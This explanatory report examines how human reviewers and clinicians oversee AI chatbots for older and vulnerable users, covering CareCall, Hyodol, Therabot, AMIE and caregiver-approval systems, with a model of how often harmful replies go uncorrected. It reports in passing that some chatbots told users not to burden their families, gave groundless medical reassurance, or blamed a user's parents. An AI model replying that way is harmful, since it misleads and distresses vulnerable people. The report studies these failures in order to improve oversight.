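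Reviewers also had to make follow-up calls and write reports. A reviewer who spent 2.8 hours on recordings still had about 13 hours for these tasks, enough for 26 half-hour phone calls. Seoul had therefore hired enough reviewers to listen to every call and still phone nearly everyone once a week.

Later deployments had far more users. In *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024) studied four municipalities with between 43 and 843 users each. Calls averaged 75 seconds in one group of users and 88 seconds in another. NAVER Cloud Japan said in a competition entry that CareCall cut the staff needed to phone 10,000 people in the Japanese city of Izumo from 100 to five, or one employee for every 2,000 people.

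The table shows how long it would take to listen to every recording once, calculated from the measured averages of 75 and 88 seconds. The calculation assumes that everyone answers every call and that Izumo's calls are weekly.

| Deployment | People | Calls per person per week | Listening time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer in Seoul, 2022 | 20–28 | 2 | 0.8–1.4 hours |
| Smallest of the four municipalities | 43 | 1 | about 1 hour |
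| Largest of the four municipalities | 843 | 1 | 18–21 hours |
| One employee in Izumo | 2,000 | 1 | 42–49 hours |

At Izumo's ratio, an employee listening full-time would not get through all the recordings. Staff would have to rely on the dashboard for most users and play only the recordings that the software had flagged. If the software missed a warning sign, staff would probably miss it too, because they would have no reason to open that recording.

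### What the reviewers noticed

Two of the Seoul reviewers learned from the calls that users had been in hospital, and phoned them to ask why and offer support. This was useful, but it came after the crisis. The calls also helped reviewers see whom to worry about. One paid more attention to users who had depression and spent most of the day in bed than to those who had jobs and friends. A worker who sees only five ratings per call would find it harder to tell these users apart.

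Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half* reports the clearest example of a rescue, which comes from Naver's own account of a case in the city of Suncheon. A welfare officer noticed signs of illness in what a user said during a call, decided to visit and found a person with cirrhosis who needed emergency care. The account shows that review can work when the reviewer is able to visit the user's home. It does not include the number of unnecessary visits or of sick users whom nobody noticed.

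The review also led to more human contact. One reviewer said a few people cried when she phoned, and told her they would not otherwise have spoken a word that day. Users and reviewers thought CareCall eased loneliness, but some of that relief may have come from the reviewers' own calls, and the two effects cannot be separated using the interviews.

### What users heard before anyone could step in

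One developer recalled with alarm that CareCall had recently told someone, "Hope you stay healthy not to burden your family." Another believed it had said "Congratulations!" to a person who felt unwell. During development, it kept inviting people to go hiking or sing karaoke with it. It is unclear whether any users heard those invitations, but someone probably heard the remark about being a burden before the developers found it.

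Like Meela's alerts, the dashboard covered the user's condition and not the quality of the AI's replies, and Seoul instructed reviewers to look for health problems. A reviewer who played the recording could have phoned to apologise, but would have had little reason to play it if the user had said they were eating and sleeping well.

In a call that Jo and colleagues quote in their 2024 study, a woman with an irregular heartbeat told CareCall she was having a check-up the next day. CareCall answered, "Don't worry. The results will be fine," and she thanked it. The researchers present the exchange as a sign that she was warming to the calls, but CareCall had no basis for the reassurance. A user who took such a reply literally might skip the appointment.

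### No promise to detect emergencies

Several users wanted CareCall to recognise an emergency and call for help. One man, whose face was partly paralysed by diabetes, feared passing out alone. Another had had a stroke the year before. The developers refused to offer this feature because they did not trust the detection enough and would not promise something that might fail even once.

As with Meela, an emergency alert helps only if someone is watching the dashboard. Each of the Seoul reviewers Jo and colleagues interviewed was on duty for 16 of the 168 hours in a week. If a user collapsed an hour after a call, CareCall would give no sign of it until the next call went unanswered, possibly several days later.

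*충주시, 9월부터 AI로 24시간 어르신 돌봄 서비스* (So Jin-seop, 2026) reports that the city of Chungju planned to introduce an AI care service for older adults in September 2026. If a person's smartphone goes unused for a long time, the system sends a message to check on them. If necessary, someone phones them, and a 24-hour control room can arrange an emergency visit. The announcement was made in August, before the service was due to start, so it has no results. The service also depends on the person regularly using a smartphone, whereas CareCall only requires them to answer a phone call.

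### Requests the reviewers could not meet

Because CareCall talked freely about daily life, users asked it for practical help, such as free lunch boxes, a refrigerator repair or someone to accompany them to the doctor. One person kept telling CareCall that they were sick and short of money and asked to talk to someone who could help, but CareCall could only suggest seeing a doctor.

The Seoul reviewers heard these requests but worked outside the departments that could grant them. "We don't have any power to connect to such social services," one said. They could sympathise and report the requests to the municipality. Another reviewer felt bad that she could not arrange for someone to accompany users who were desperate for company at a medical appointment.

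Some other municipalities used the same software, but social welfare officers reviewed the calls themselves and had the authority to act on what they heard. When they learned that a user needed food, they could enrol the person in a lunch-box programme.

In Seoul, problems were still escalated through reports to officials, but those officials already had a full workload, and the study does not include the outcome of any report. A city that hires separate reviewers could let them book simple services directly, or set a deadline for officials to answer each report. Otherwise, a user may explain a problem to both CareCall and a reviewer and still get no help.

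Some municipalities also wanted CareCall to ask about medication or to give a dementia screening questionnaire. The developers could make the LLM more likely to ask a particular question but could not guarantee it, so if a recording does not mention missed tablets, the subject may simply not have come up. Jo, Kim and colleagues point out in *Incorporating Multi-Stakeholder Perspectives in Evaluating and Auditing of Health Chatbots* that a conventional chatbot with fixed questions would ask such questions more dependably, though it would be worse at open conversation.

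### Why some users preferred the machine

Some users found calls from people a burden. One workshop participant with depression disliked turning down friends who phoned to suggest dinner, but didn't feel this discomfort with an AI. Another felt sorry for officials who had to make check-up calls at weekends, presumably because they had been too busy during the week. A third user preferred the AI and found the officials' calls perfunctory because they asked only one or two questions.

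After-session review suits these users better than having a facilitator on the line. They can talk without having to be polite to anyone, and a human phones only if there seems to be a reason. But CareCall spares officials less trouble than the second user supposed, because someone may listen to the recording. Users consented to the collection of their health information, but like Meela's users, they may forget this during a chat.

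### A version that remembers earlier calls

In the Seoul pilot, CareCall could not remember previous conversations. It kept asking people with severe back pain whether they had been for a walk, and reviewers felt awkward listening to this. Reviewers had collected users' health histories before the pilot, but the system did not use them.

Naver added a memory feature in September 2022. After each call, an LLM summarises what the user said about health, meals, sleep, pets and places they visit, and the system can refer to this in the next call. The 2024 study compared 576 calls to 66 people who had the memory version with 676 calls to 81 people who had the old one. It used only calls from each person's first ten weeks.

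| Calls in which the user … | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| gave details of a health problem | 59.4% | 26.9% |
| gave details of their medical care | 31.8% | 13.5% |
| gave details of physical activity | 11.6% | 22.3% |
| expressed appreciation | 87.7% | 49.9% |

The figures probably overstate the effect of memory. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and they removed 27 people from the memory group because CareCall had never referred back to anything they had said. Some of those 27 may have said very little about their health, leaving CareCall nothing to refer back to, while equally quiet people stayed in the other group. A second finding avoids this problem because it concerns only the memory group, where people gave more details as CareCall referred to earlier calls more often.

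More detail gives a reviewer more to act on. In her tenth call, one woman said she needed a knee replacement but could not afford it. CareCall could not help with the cost, but a municipal worker might know of a subsidy.

CareCall's memory also caused new problems. Some people with conditions that would never improve disliked hearing about them every week. Officials may want those regular updates, but Jo, Kim and colleagues note that a human worker can sense when a subject is sensitive and drop it or ask in another way. Some users became uneasy about privacy because CareCall's specific questions showed that the system kept their health information. Letting users delete this information would respect their wishes, but officials might then miss a serious illness.

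### People who don't answer, or hardly speak

Reviewers can listen only to calls that people answer. *Who is left behind?*, by Choi, Khor and colleagues, followed 2,990 people in Jeongeup, a rural area with many older residents. The participants' average age was 78, and all had agreed to receive CareCall. Each was due 12 or 13 calls over three months, and 11.2% answered none.

People who had lower incomes, had more difficulty with everyday activities, or lived with others were more likely never to answer. Among those who answered at least once, people who lived alone or had more symptoms of depression missed fewer calls. CareCall therefore seems to reach many lonely people but miss some of the frailest.

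In the municipalities covered by the 2024 memory study, officials contacted people who missed a certain number of calls in a row. Under the same rule, officials in Jeongeup would have had to contact about 335 people who never answered. Phoning each of them for five minutes would take about 28 hours, and some would probably not answer a human either, so someone would have to visit them.

In *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls*, Khor and Choi sorted 2,727 Jeongeup users into six groups by how they talked. The largest group, 24%, answered reliably but spoke little. Another 9% rarely responded. Only 31% were in the two groups that talked expressively or took part steadily and cheerfully.

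The dashboard may rate a short answer such as "fine" as positive even when the person is not fine. A human listener might notice a weak voice or a long pause, so reviewers with limited time could play some recordings from the users who say the least, as well as the ones the software flags.

The two Jeongeup studies' findings on smartphones seem to conflict. Choi and colleagues found that smartphone owners missed more calls, while Khor and Choi found that more engaged users were more likely to own a smartphone. Both could be true if smartphone owners are out more often but talk more when they answer. Khor and Choi also measured more than answered calls, including how varied people's words were and how long they stayed silent.

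### CareCall in 2026

CareCall has grown quickly since the Seoul pilot. It was running in 20 municipalities in May 2022. By August 2024, according to the Naver announcement in Asia Business Daily, it had reached 128 of South Korea's 229 municipalities and 30,000 users, twice as many as a year earlier. That is about 234 users per municipality on average. If each received one call a week, one worker could listen to all of a municipality's calls in five to six hours a week.

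Naver Cloud says the calls can also give safety advice during severe weather and ask about damage afterwards. Each new task gives users another reason to report problems that somebody has to deal with.

In November 2026 the news site Newsway reported that Naver had given CareCall its own terms of use and was expanding it from local governments into private healthcare. This expansion could make it less likely that a review leads to help. A municipal welfare officer who learns that a user has no food can arrange some, but an employee of a private clinic may be in the same position as the Seoul reviewers.

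Naver has also published an evaluation, *네이버 케어콜 사회적가치 측정* (2026), for which researchers at Yonsei University surveyed institutions that had adopted CareCall and analysed public data. The survey covered effects such as administrative efficiency, use of preventive healthcare and emotional isolation. Institutions are a more reliable source on their own workload than on how isolated the users feel.

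### Hyodol, a doll that is always there

Some local governments provide companion dolls for people's homes. One of these, Hyodol, is soft and looks like a small child. It converses using ChatGPT and prewritten scripts, reminds its user to eat and take medication, and tells them it loves them. Its maker says that about 14,500 are in use in South Korea, including some owned by individuals and some in nursing homes. Segye Ilbo reported in June 2026 that 124 local governments were using another doll, Chorongi.

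If a Hyodol user consents in advance, the company shares with welfare workers certain recordings of what the user says about sleep, mood, meals and pain. Tuoi Tre News does not report how many users each worker follows, how quickly anyone listens to the recordings, or what happens after a worrying remark.

Listening to every conversation with a Hyodol doll would be much harder than listening to every CareCall call, because a doll can talk all day. ElliQ's users in New York spent about two hours and 20 minutes a week with their devices. If Hyodol's users did the same, 28 of them would produce about 65 hours of conversation a week, compared with less than three hours for a Seoul reviewer's caseload. Sharing only selected recordings makes the work manageable and protects some of the user's privacy, but a conversation in which the doll gave bad advice about money might fall outside the four subjects.

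The selection could also miss growing dependence. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old who lives alone in Yongin, received her doll from the municipality. She had become severely depressed after back surgery and has limited contact with her daughter. She says she prefers the doll to people, because "when I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt". A worker who received recordings about her sleep, meals, mood and pain might conclude that she was doing well, and would have to ask her to find out whether she was seeing fewer people.

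## Clinicians who monitor every conversation: Therabot and AMIE

Seoul's reviewers listened for trouble in users' lives and had little reason to check what CareCall had told users. In clinical studies of Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, and AMIE, Google's medical-interview system, trained staff also checked the AI's side of every conversation, and the researchers counted how often staff stepped in. Neither team designed its study for older adults. Participants in the Therabot trial were 34 on average, according to the review *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*. In the AMIE study, 51% of patients were under 50, 39% were 50 or older, and the rest gave no age. The counts of staff interventions are still useful because RiverSpring and the Korean cities gave none for their services.

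### A chatbot with staff reading every reply

Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing Therabot since 2019. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that the first version wrote as if it were suicidal and the second kept blaming the user's problems on her parents. For the later version, the team trained an LLM further on mental-health dialogues that experts had selected. Users type to it in a smartphone app.

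*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports on 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted the Therabot group every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four without prompts. The 95% who used it at all averaged 260 messages and a little over six hours of use.

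Scores on the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire that RiverSpring also used, fell by 6.1 points in four weeks in the Therabot group and by 2.6 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more with Therabot. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) quotes an average reduction of 51% in depressive symptoms, but that figure describes the Therabot group alone and so includes any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. The waiting list's improvement is also a reason for caution about RiverSpring's results, because RiverSpring had no such comparison group.

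The trial had weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and because they had answered an online advertisement for an AI study, they were probably more open to AI than most people. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an expert review of the trial, adds that about 60% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree and about 27% were already receiving treatment.

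According to the same review, trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies, but only after the app had sent them. If a reply was inappropriate, someone contacted the participant to correct it. This is closer to after-session review than to live supervision, since a participant could read a reply and act on it before staff saw it. The software also had its own safeguards for high-risk chats. Crisis Now reports that users could keep talking while Therabot attempted crisis intervention, whereas ARC was supposed to end the session.

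### Twenty-eight contacts

Staff contacted participants 15 times about safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for instance after it had given medical advice. In a group of 106 people, that is 14.2 safety contacts and 12.3 corrections per 100 participants. One person in repeated crisis could account for several contacts, so the share of participants who needed one may have been well below 26%, the two rates combined.

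The rate per hour is easier to apply to other settings. About 101 people used Therabot for an average of 6.18 hours each, or roughly 620 hours in total, with one contact for every 22 hours of conversation. If ten care home residents each used it for two hours and 20 minutes a week, like ElliQ's users in New York, and needed help at the same rate, staff would have to contact one of them about once a week. The real figure would probably be lower, because Therabot's participants had serious symptoms when they joined the trial, but a home that bought such a system for depressed residents should expect roughly this rate.

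More than half of the contacts were about the user rather than a chatbot mistake. A better language model would reduce the corrections, but people would still have suicidal thoughts, and they may disclose more of them to a chatbot they trust. Somebody would have to respond, and in a care home that person needs to be trained and on duty when the message is found.

The 13 corrections are only the mistakes that staff noticed. If staff noticed 80% of Therabot's mistakes, it made about 16. The trial also cannot show how users would have fared without monitoring, because staff monitored everyone who had the chatbot. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* nevertheless classes Therabot as having no human assistance, because its definition covers people who introduce a chatbot or guide its use, but not those who monitor it.

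In July 2026, Dartmouth repeated the Therabot researchers' warning that such systems can endanger users in crisis if no clinician oversees them. It also reported that the chatbot was in beta testing, with several further trials finishing or about to start. Two of the researchers, Nicholas Jacobson and Michael Heinz, have founded a company to bring Therabot to market, so they have a financial interest in its success. The researchers' argument for using AI is the shortage of therapists. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson says there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. The same shortage limits how many clinicians could read chatbot transcripts.

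### A doctor on the call

AMIE's supervisors could step in sooner. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE between April and November 2025 at a large primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One hundred patients each had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, summarised what it had understood and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

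A second doctor watched each conversation live. The patient joined a video call and shared their screen, while the supervising doctor kept their own camera and microphone off. Seven internists from the hospital did this work, after training in the study's safety rules. They had instructions to interrupt the chat in any of four situations:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
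- significant distress in the patient because of the AI;
- a potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement;
- a request from the patient to stop.

Once the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call, answered questions and corrected any mistakes they had noticed. A patient might therefore believe something false during the chat, but would normally be corrected before the appointment and before acting on it. The team paused recruitment after the first ten patients until staff had read all the transcripts and checked that the supervision was working.

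These rules are much clearer than the one in the fraud role-plays, but applying the third still requires medical knowledge that volunteers usually lack.

### No stops, three remarks

The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 conversations. On three occasions, a supervisor spoke to the patient about what was said in the conversation, either during it or just after. One doctor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and found none. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. A third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

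| | Therabot | AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| People given the AI | 106 | 100 |
| Typical use | 260 messages over several weeks | one conversation |
| When staff saw a reply | after the app had sent it | at the same time as the patient |
| Staff acted on the user's safety | 15 times (14.2 per 100 people) | twice (2 per 100) |
| Staff corrected the AI | 13 times (12.3 per 100) | once (1 per 100) |

The gap in the rates does not show that AMIE was safer. Each Therabot user had far more conversation with the AI, often about suicide or eating, whereas AMIE's clinic excluded mental-health complaints, pregnancy and anyone who needed emergency care. Even with such exclusions, users may raise subjects that an AI was not approved to handle. Two of the 114 people who began a chat with AMIE wanted help with an excluded problem that their booking had not mentioned, and the study did not count them among the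 100.

A hundred conversations without a stop are compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three. Halfway through, the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were slow. Each model therefore handled only about 50 conversations, so the upper limit for either one alone is about 6%.

The evidence that supervisors did not overlook a serious mistake is stronger here than in the fraud study. Three other doctors later rated each of the 98 conversations in the analysis, nearly all favourably. Their few unfavourable ratings were for gaps, such as an incomplete family history in four cases and an incomplete medication history in one. A supervisor can easily fail to notice that AMIE has not asked a question, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

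Patients also knew that a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that this discouraged them from testing AMIE, for example with claims they had found online. The same patients might challenge AMIE more at home with nobody monitoring the call, and its replies might then be worse.

### What the supervision cost

Each conversation took one physician's full attention, which Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge is resource-intensive. Much of the effort went into helping patients connect, which involved passwords, microphone permissions and screen sharing. After that, the supervisors mostly watched. They reported that conversations with older patients often ran long, because these patients typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories. A care home that budgeted supervision time from the Boston averages would set aside too little.

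The supervision also excluded some patients. They needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screen, and about 7% of those enrolled still could not finish because of trouble with their devices. People over 60 made more than half of the practice's urgent-care visits during the study, but most participants were younger. Meela and CareCall can reach many of the people this arrangement excluded, but without live supervision.

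The patient's own doctor was supposed to provide a further check by reading the transcript before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, doctors reported that they had not had a chance to read it. One reason was that research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. A care home would face similar delays if a summary had to pass through two or three people before reaching the nurse.

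### Why rare failures are easy to miss

Therabot's users sent about 26,000 messages. If each message got one reply, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. If reading an exchange took 20 seconds, a reviewer would need about 146 hours to read everything and would make a correction about once every 11 hours.

People watching for a rare event usually detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey of how people use automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military, which attributes both complacency and automation bias to the way people divide their attention. A supervisor with other things to do will take attention away from whatever has caused no trouble so far, such as a chatbot that has given 1,999 good replies.

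Fatigue was probably a small problem in Boston, where seven doctors shared 100 conversations over eight months, or about 14 each. A care worker who watches one conversation after another all afternoon has a harder job. Nobody planted a false statement to see whether the doctors would notice it, so their detection rate is unknown.

Automation bias can lead even an attentive supervisor to accept an AI's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after showing them an AI's suggestion, which was deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists' share of correct ratings dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better but still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

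The radiologists had to give their own answer, while a supervisor only has to object to someone else's. That should make the supervisor's task easier when a reply is plainly dangerous. When a reply is plausible, the supervisor is in much the same position as the radiologists, having read a confident answer before starting to think about the question. The doctors could not have used AMIE's own confidence to decide where to look, either. It rose during conversations, but Brodeur and colleagues found no link between higher confidence and a more accurate diagnosis.

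Whether people correct an AI's mistakes depends on effort and attitude as well as expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI. In a care home, a correction may mean interrupting a contented resident, finding a nurse and writing a report. Staff who volunteer to run AI sessions are also likely to be those who like the technology.

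Researchers disagree about how strong automation bias is in ordinary work. A meta-analysis of clinical decision software, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that faulty advice made a wrong judgement 26% more likely, a much smaller effect than in the mammogram experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks similar to their real work.

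The bias may also depend less on machines than its name suggests. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of the label, so distrusting AI does not by itself protect a supervisor from the effect.

Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Jabbour and colleagues found biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the software showed visual explanations. Testing supervisors with planted errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists, is more promising. It would show the organisation how many errors its staff notice and give the staff a reason to keep looking.

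### How many harmful replies remain

A simple model shows how noticing and timing combine:

harmful replies left uncorrected = N × e × (1 − d × t)

Here N is the number of sessions, e is the chance that a session contains one harmful reply, d is the chance that the supervisor notices it, and t is the chance that someone then acts in time. A correction requires both noticing and timely action, so d and t are multiplied.

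If e = 1%, d = 0.8 and t = 0.9, ten of every 1,000 sessions contain a harmful reply. The supervisor corrects 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of these in time, which leaves an average of 2.8 sessions where the harmful reply is not corrected in time. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe Therabot or AMIE.

Now suppose a reviewer reads the transcripts the next day. That is soon enough to prevent some harms, but too late if a reply advised the user to take a second dose that night. If five of the ten harmful replies cause harm before morning, t is 0 for those five and might still be 0.9 for the other five, an average of 0.45. With the same d, 6.4 harmful replies remain.

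| Arrangement (illustrative) | d | t | Left of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0 | – | 10 |
| Live supervisor | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Next-day reviewer | 0.8 | 0.45 | 6.4 |
| Next-day reviewer who misses nothing | 1 | 0.45 | 5.5 |
| Live supervisor who notices as often as the very experienced radiologists | 0.455 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Live supervisor who notices as often as the inexperienced radiologists | 0.198 | 0.9 | 8.2 |

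A reviewer who misses nothing but reads the conversations the next morning does worse than an ordinary supervisor who watches them live, because careful reading cannot make up for the delay. But an ordinary next-day reviewer does better than a live supervisor who defers to the AI as much as the inexperienced radiologists did. The radiologists' figures are only a stand-in, since misrating a mammogram is different from overlooking a reply.

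Several services fall between these two speeds. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a health chatbot whose operator, Alan, requires a physician to rate each reply within 15 minutes. In the pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, software raised a safety alert for 8% of users, and staff reviewed every alert within two hours. None of the alerts called for outreach under the study's criteria. That is reassuring about those users, but reviewers who see only false alarms have little reason to read the next alert carefully. At the slow end, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial of a generative version of the chatbot Woebot in which researchers read all the generated text after the trial had finished. They found no failures of the chatbot's technical safeguards, but a review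 that late could have helped only later users.

Better software can achieve as much as a supervisor. If e fell from 1% to 0.28%, 2.8 harmful replies would remain without any supervision. The model treats e and d as independent, but they probably are not, so the two remedies may interfere with each other. If developers halved e to 0.5% and the supervisor, seeing fewer failures, noticed only 50% of them instead of 80%, 5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 2.75 harmful replies would remain, and nearly all the benefit of the better software would be lost.

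The model leaves out the supervisor's own mistakes, such as overriding a good reply or needlessly frightening a user. *AI Consilium* cites two randomised trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which doctors working with an AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, so a human correction is not necessarily an improvement. The formula also counts a correction in full even when the original reply has already upset someone.

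A live supervisor who spends half an hour on each of the 1,000 sessions works 500 hours and corrects 7.2 harmful replies, or about 69 hours per correction. A next-day reviewer who reads each transcript in five minutes works 83 hours and corrects 3.6, or about 23 hours per correction. The reviewer takes a third as much time per correction but leaves more than twice as many harmful replies uncorrected. An organisation with enough staff to supervise only some sessions live would do best to choose those where a bad reply does damage within minutes, such as conversations about medicines or chest pain. It would have to predict which conversations those will be, and the two patients in Boston whose real concerns emerged only during the chat suggest that it will sometimes guess wrong.

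## Family members who prepare, approve or restrict what the AI does

The AMIE study had a doctor on every call, which few families could arrange, but many people with dementia already get help from a relative. Relatives know the person's medicines, friends and painful memories, and cost the AI's operator nothing. They have little time to spare, though. Unpaid caregivers of people with dementia provide an average of five hours of care a day, according to figures that Zhao and colleagues cite. Several recent systems try to use relatives' knowledge without requiring them to sit through every conversation.

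### Preparing a robot to talk about someone's life

Zhao and colleagues' photograph sessions with the robot Pepper ran on a system called Speaking Memories. They designed it so that a caregiver could shape the conversation without attending it:

1. The caregiver adds photographs and notes to the web portal, MemoryLane. The portal's questions also cover mobility, meaningful activities and what matters most to the person, so the answers include habits, preferences and emotional triggers.
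2. Before the session, a computer near the robot downloads this profile.
3. Whenever the person speaks, the software writes a new prompt for the language model, GPT-4o. The prompt contains the profile, the photograph on the screen, the conversation so far, recent pictures of the person's face and advice on talking to people with dementia.
4. A final check looks for unsafe or overly demanding language before the robot speaks.

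The caregiver can keep a photograph off the screen by leaving it out, but a note to GPT-4o gives less control over the conversation. If the note says that a woman becomes upset about her late brother, GPT-4o will probably follow it as an instruction, but its output could still include a question about whether she grew up with brothers.

The team first showed the robot to two dementia-care experts and some older adults at a senior centre. It then ran full sessions between July and September 2025 with six healthy older adults at another centre and 11 people with dementia in assisted living and memory care. The team had to discard data from five of the healthy participants because it lacked their signed consent forms, so the results come from 12 people who each had one session.

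Six of the people with dementia used the robot's own computer, and five used a faster external one. The external computer cut the average wait for a reply from 9.3 to 5.9 seconds, which helps because long pauses can interrupt recall or make someone with dementia anxious. Raters judged 88% of the replies relevant with the robot's own computer and 92% with the external one, so a session of about 17 turns still included one or two irrelevant replies on average. Zhao and colleagues add that GPT-4o sometimes used language that was too complicated or culturally insensitive, or failed to connect its reply to the person's life.

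On five-point scales, the people with dementia gave the robot between 4.0 and 4.7. Caregivers were nearly as willing to recommend it (4.5) but rated the dialogue only 3.5. The dialogue score combined three questions, including whether the conversation reflected the person's background or memories, which was the main purpose of the preparation. Nobody tried the robot without a profile, so the study did not measure how much the caregivers' work improved the conversations.

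The study also did not test whether a prepared robot can manage on its own, because a caregiver and a researcher attended every session. Some participants needed a caregiver's help to start or use the interface. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the quality of a session depended heavily on how caregivers prepared the person, read their behaviour and intervened when necessary. One woman over 85 was resistant and agitated before her session began, and it lasted five minutes, with four exchanges. Her family could not have predicted her mood that afternoon in a profile written the week before.

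The study required a willing caregiver and excluded anyone who had no personal photographs, music or videos. Care home staff could write profiles for residents without families, but they would know much less about the residents' lives, and the task would add to their workload.

### Medical records that the AI can read but not change

In *AI-Care*, Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a voice assistant for people with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias whose relatives often help from a distance. Users can ask it to add calendar entries or to-do items, and it answers questions about their medicines and allergies. Its medication list has to be right, whereas a reminiscence robot can get a detail of a wedding wrong without much harm.

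Caregivers control the list of medicines and allergies. The assistant can read this list but not change it, so a misunderstanding could not delete a penicillin allergy. The assistant can edit the calendar and to-do list, where a misunderstanding could put a dentist's appointment on the wrong day.

The software also checks each request at three points. Before planning anything, it looks for allergy conflicts, breaches of medication rules and missing permissions. While collecting the details, it can reject a single item, such as a to-do entry that conflicts with a known allergy. Just before it changes any data, it checks the complete action again. If a request is unclear, the assistant asks for clarification. It logs every change so that the caregiver can review and correct it.

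Four women with mild to moderate impairment, with an average age of 84, tried a version separate from the caregiving platform. They created a to-do item, added something to the calendar and checked their allergy list. They rated the assistant 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 4.5 for competence, and all wanted it on the platform. The paper does not describe anyone making a dangerous request or putting a mistake in the records, so the pilot is better evidence of ease of use than of safety.

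The design depends on the relative keeping the records up to date. Suppose a hospital halves a dose on Tuesday and a daughter in another city updates the list on Sunday. For five days, the assistant will tell her mother the old dose as if it were current. The mother may know that the dose has changed, but she cannot correct the list because the restriction that stops the AI from changing it also applies to her. The assistant could reduce this risk by saying when someone last checked the list.

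### What preparation cannot cover

Preparation works best against a danger that someone can name in advance, such as an allergy, but it cannot show what has happened since.

Mathur, Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *A Collaborative Approach to Support Medication Management in Older Adults*, warn that an ordinary reminder can cause an overdose, because a person with mild cognitive impairment may forget having taken the tablet and take it again. Their system therefore asked users whether they had taken their medication. Some users replied with questions such as "Are you sure I have not taken it?" The device had the schedule but no way to check, whereas a family member in the next room could have looked in the pillbox.

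A relative can also tell the software in advance which subjects to avoid and whom to call in an emergency, but someone still has to comfort the person when they are distressed or answer the emergency call.

### Approving the AI's questions one at a time

A relative can also approve what the AI says before the user hears it. Lai, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiver-in-the-Loop AI*, designed such a system for people with early dementia who use digital reminders. When the person marks a task as done, GPT-4 drafts a follow-up question to find out whether they really did it. The caregiver approves the question, edits it or writes a different one. Software then rates the person's answer as high, medium or low concern.

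Two family caregivers helped design the questions and recommended asking about things the person could see instead of things they had to remember. "How many pills are left in your morning pillbox?" is better than "Did you take your medication?" because it gives the person something to check.

The researchers tested the idea only in a simulation. They used 64 reminders from two households and left out medication because of the risk of bad advice. GPT-4 wrote both the questions and the answers, and the team simulated the caregiver's feedback. When the software had background information on the household, it rated 189 of 192 answers correctly. In one of its three mistakes, it underrated the urgency of a call to a radiology department about a cancellation list. Real answers would probably be harder to rate than GPT-4's, and the model already had trouble with ambiguous ones such as "I don't remember."

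Lai and colleagues ask whether their system would relieve caregivers or just give them a different job, monitoring the AI. The answer depends largely on the number of reminders. The two households in the simulation had sent two or three a day. One household in *Remindful* (2026), a study of a reminder system for dementia, received 979 in eight weeks, or more than 17 a day. At that household's rate, if each reminder led to a new question that took the caregiver 20 seconds to approve, approvals would take about 40 minutes a week. Approving a question once and reusing it would take much less time and make rubber-stamping less likely.

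### When an app requires a second person's face

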